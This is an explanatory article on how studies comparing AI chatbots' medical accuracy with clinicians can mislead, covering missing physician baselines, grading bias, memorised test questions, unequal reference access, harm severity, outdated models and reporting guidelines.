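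No physician answered the 212 questions. The 2025 preprint gives no error rate for physicians, and the press release gives no source for its "roughly double" comparison, which implies a human error rate of about 10% to 12%. That is close to a commonly cited estimate that 10% to 15% of all diagnoses are wrong, so the comparison may be based on that estimate. *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms* (Newman-Toker, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the estimate comes from expert opinion and that the overall rate in practice is unknown.

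Measured rates vary greatly. Four of the six figures in the table are cited by Newman-Toker and colleagues. The fifth comes from *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of English general practices, and the sixth from *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, in which physicians worked through simulated cases of hormone disorders.

| What the researchers examined | Error rate |
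|---|---|
| Expert opinion about all diagnoses | 10–15% |
| 7,926 hospital records | 0.4% |
| 1,957 American primary care records | 2.4% |
| 2,057 English general practice consultations | 4.3% |
| 348 primary care visits by people trained to act as patients | 13% |
| 111 attempts at hormone disorder cases | 47% |

Some of this variation is real, but much of it depends on what counts as an error and which cases are in the denominator. Newman-Toker and colleagues give the example of radiologists, who make errors on roughly 30% of abnormal X-rays but about 4% of all X-rays, because most are normal.

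The AI error rate of 24% is about 60 times the lowest physician error rate in the table and half the highest. Neither ratio is a fair comparison, because the physicians in those studies were doing different tasks. The 95% interval for the AI error rate, about 19% to 30%, does not account for this difference in tasks.

The AI error rate also depended on the cut-off used in marking. One physician rated each response from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted it as accurate if it scored at least 3, which the scale defines as "average". About 56% of responses scored 4 or 5, so a cut-off one point higher would have raised the error rate from 24% to about 44%. A fair comparison would need physicians to answer the same 212 questions, and graders to mark both sets of answers in the same way without knowing who wrote them.

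### Answer keys and graders

Even a multiple-choice examination can have wrong answers in its key, either by mistake or because medical advice has changed. If 3 of 60 keyed answers are wrong, someone who knows every correct answer will score 57, or 95%. If the AI and the clinicians all lose those three points, the comparison is barely affected. But an AI system that learned the key from a published copy of the examination would gain the three points while a well-informed clinician lost them, giving the AI a false lead of 5 percentage points.

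Researchers can ask independent experts to check the answer key before anyone sees the scores. Checking only the questions that the AI system got wrong would introduce a new bias, since corrections could only raise its score.

Guidelines are a convenient answer key for open-ended questions, but the right treatment for a particular patient may differ from them. In the infectious disease review, 14 of the 31 studies (45%) judged answers only by whether they matched guidelines, without clinical context.

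Graders may also be influenced by knowing whose answer they are marking. The three physicians who marked the Melbourne answers saw the nurse's answer first, labelled "Nurses", followed by the chatbots' answers in random order without their names. They could compare the chatbots fairly with each other, but not with the nurses. Even without the label, the graders could easily have told the nurses' answers from the chatbots', because the nurses wrote notes with a median length of 25 words, while the chatbots' medians ranged from 83 to 137. Someone outside the grading team can rewrite all the answers in a common format, although this may remove differences in clarity that matter to patients.

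The difference in length can affect scores. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*, an article about the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, senior researcher Jonathan Chen suggests that physicians who feel sure of a diagnosis may not spend time explaining their steps. The trial's graders gave credit for the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Under such a scheme, a physician who gives the right diagnosis with a short explanation could score lower than an AI system that writes everything out.

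Using an AI grader doesn't remove the problem. Arawjo found that running significance tests directly on AI graders' scores raises the false positive rate, even when those scores agree almost perfectly with human ones. His software uses a smaller set of human marks to estimate and correct the AI grader's bias.

### Questions the AI system has seen before

The text that LLMs learn from may include published examination questions and their answers. Suppose an AI system would get 75% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to 12 of the 60 in a test. It will get those 12 right and, on average, 36 of the other 48, for a score of 80%. An interval around that score describes its accuracy on a mixture of new and memorised questions, but a hospital needs to know its accuracy on new patients.

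Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published between late November 2022 and the end of 2024 and found that 99 (40.2%) used publicly available test data. The models in those 99 studies could have memorised the cases, although public availability alone doesn't show that they did. Removing questions that are already online, as Sadeq and colleagues did, reduces the risk. New, unpublished questions are safer if researchers also keep them out of any service that may use them for training.

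Clinicians may have seen published questions too, especially if they used the same question bank to prepare for an examination. This would bias the comparison toward the clinicians, but researchers can at least ask them whether they had seen the questions.

### What clinicians could look up

Clinicians at work can consult references and colleagues, but researchers often test them without either. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that a Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation. To interpret that comparison, readers need to know what resources the doctors could use. When Microsoft tested an earlier diagnostic system in 2025, the physicians averaged about 20%, but they worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. That result shows how well they diagnosed very hard cases from memory, which is not how they would work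 with a real patient.

In the running example, the AI system's lead would disappear if looking things up helped the clinician answer just six more questions correctly. The trial by Goh and colleagues was more realistic in this respect, because both groups of physicians could use their normal reference sources.

Time and effort also affect the comparison. In the study of hormone disorders, the physicians spent an average of nine minutes on each case and looked at 48% of the available test results. They might have looked at more if a real patient's health had depended on it. An AI system given the whole record isn't limited by time or effort in this way, and one with web search has a further advantage over a clinician without it. Researchers should report what information and tools each side had, and for how long.

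Closed-book results are still relevant to some decisions. A doctor in an emergency may have no time to look anything up, and a licensing examination is meant to test what candidates know. The test conditions should match the situation the paper draws conclusions about.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Scoring each answer as correct or incorrect gives a harmless slip the same weight as a fatal mistake. Suppose the AI system and the clinician each answer 48 of 60 questions correctly. Their accuracy is identical, even if four of the AI system's 12 errors would endanger a patient and only one of the clinician's 12 would.

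With 60 questions, a significance test is unlikely to detect a difference in dangerous errors this small. If the two sides answered separate sets, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.36 when one side makes four dangerous errors and the other makes one. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take well over 200 questions per side. Even if the AI system made no dangerous errors in 60 questions, the Wilson interval for its true rate would extend to 6%.

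Mingole and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were similar in accuracy but differed more in harm. Physicians judged 84.6% of GPT-4o's responses and 82.5% of GPT-3.5's to be accurate, but they rated 80.8% of GPT-4o's responses as not harmful, compared with 62.5% of GPT-3.5's. With only 26 responses from GPT-4o and 40 from GPT-3.5, the interval for the 18-point gap in harm runs from about −5 to 37 points. The participants also chose which model to use, so the two models answered different questions.

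The abstract of the published version, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2026), reports that physicians flagged about a third of all responses as potentially harmful. This is not a good estimate of how often chatbots give harmful advice in everyday use, because the competition offered $1,000 for the submission that physicians rated most harmful, which gave participants a reason to look for bad answers.

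In Melbourne, Azure was considerably less accurate than Alice but scored slightly higher for safety, at 97.9% against 96.4%. This is plausible because many of Azure's "errors" were refusals to answer questions outside its supplied information.

The infectious disease review describes a study of 84 blood culture cases in which 13% of the LLMs' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the specialists' (p = 0.047). Many of the LLMs' errors involved failing to recommend a heart scan when an infection might have spread to the heart or blood vessels. The review also describes GPT-3.5 recommending that patients with a type of fungal meningitis start HIV treatment within two weeks, although a randomised trial had found that starting so early increases deaths.

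The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes a test in which a chatbot recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of emergency scenarios. Sending a healthy person to hospital mainly wastes time and money, but telling someone with an emergency to wait may kill them. A chatbot that made only the first of these errors could have the same overall accuracy as one that made only the second.

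Severity is a matter of judgement, so grading it requires blinded graders and clear definitions, just as grading accuracy does. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports a test of five chatbots on 250 health questions. Just over half the answers were correct, and the researcher considered about one in five of the wrong ones dangerous. That is about one answer in ten overall, but another grader might have judged different answers dangerous. Researchers could define dangerous errors in advance, report them separately for AI and clinicians, and set a much smaller margin for them than for errors in general.

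### Precise results for old models

A paper may appear long after the models it tested have been replaced. Mingole and colleagues collected the models' responses in autumn 2024 and were due to present the work at a conference in June 2026, but the press release says in the present tense that AI chatbots "respond" with nearly 76% accuracy. A larger sample would have given a more precise estimate of how the 2024 models performed, but it would not have shown how the models in use by 2026 performed.

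News reports can hide the delay. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, May 2026) describes a comparison of emergency room diagnoses by physicians and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and has since replaced. The "now" in the title is wrong because the result is about an old model, even if newer models are probably better.

If an old model clearly beat clinicians under fair conditions, a stronger successor probably will too, but a finding that the old model fell short is much weaker evidence about its successor. Either way, the successor needs its own test, because an update may improve diagnosis while also changing how often the model refuses to answer or how cautious its advice is.

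Readers need to know exactly which model the researchers tested. A name such as ChatGPT is not enough, because the company can change the model behind it. In the radiology review, all 246 studies named the model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version and only 35.8% gave the date the researchers used it.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Suh and colleagues based their radiology review on two reporting guidelines from 2024. MI-CLEAR-LLM lists the minimum information that studies of LLM accuracy in healthcare should report, and TRIPOD-LLM extends an older guideline for studies of diagnostic and prognostic models. The table shows some of the items they checked.

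| Item | Studies that met it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | 68 of 246 (27.6%) |
| Full prompts | 101 of 246 (41.1%) |
| Number of times the researchers asked each question | 56 of 246 (22.8%) |
| Whether human readers were blinded, and how | 20 of 47 (42.6%) |
| P-value correction, with three or more readers | 15 of 82 (18.3%) |
| Suitable method for several readers | 11 of 82 (13.4%) |

"Readers" here means LLMs and people together. Of the studies that used suitable methods, six used Cochran's Q, three used mixed-effects models and two used a related regression method. No one can repeat a test without its prompts or judge a p-value that isn't adjusted for multiple comparisons, but the low percentages don't mean that the other studies reached wrong conclusions.

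Reporting did not clearly improve after TRIPOD-LLM appeared in July 2024. The share of studies giving the exact model version was 26.6% before and 28.7% after, a non-significant difference compatible with anything from a 9-point fall to a 13-point rise. The share giving full prompts fell significantly, from 51.6% to 30.3%. But the review is a weak test of the guidelines because it ended only five months after TRIPOD-LLM appeared, and researchers had probably finished many of the later studies before they could have read it.

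None of the items that Suh and colleagues checked concerns confidence intervals, margins or the reason for the sample size, so a study could meet every one of them and still present a non-significant result on 25 questions as a match. CHART, a 2025 guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, includes items on sample size, the model, prompts, evaluation and data analysis, but has no separate item for a margin. Researchers who want to claim that an AI system matches clinicians can also use the CONSORT checklist for non-inferiority and equivalence trials, which covers the margin.
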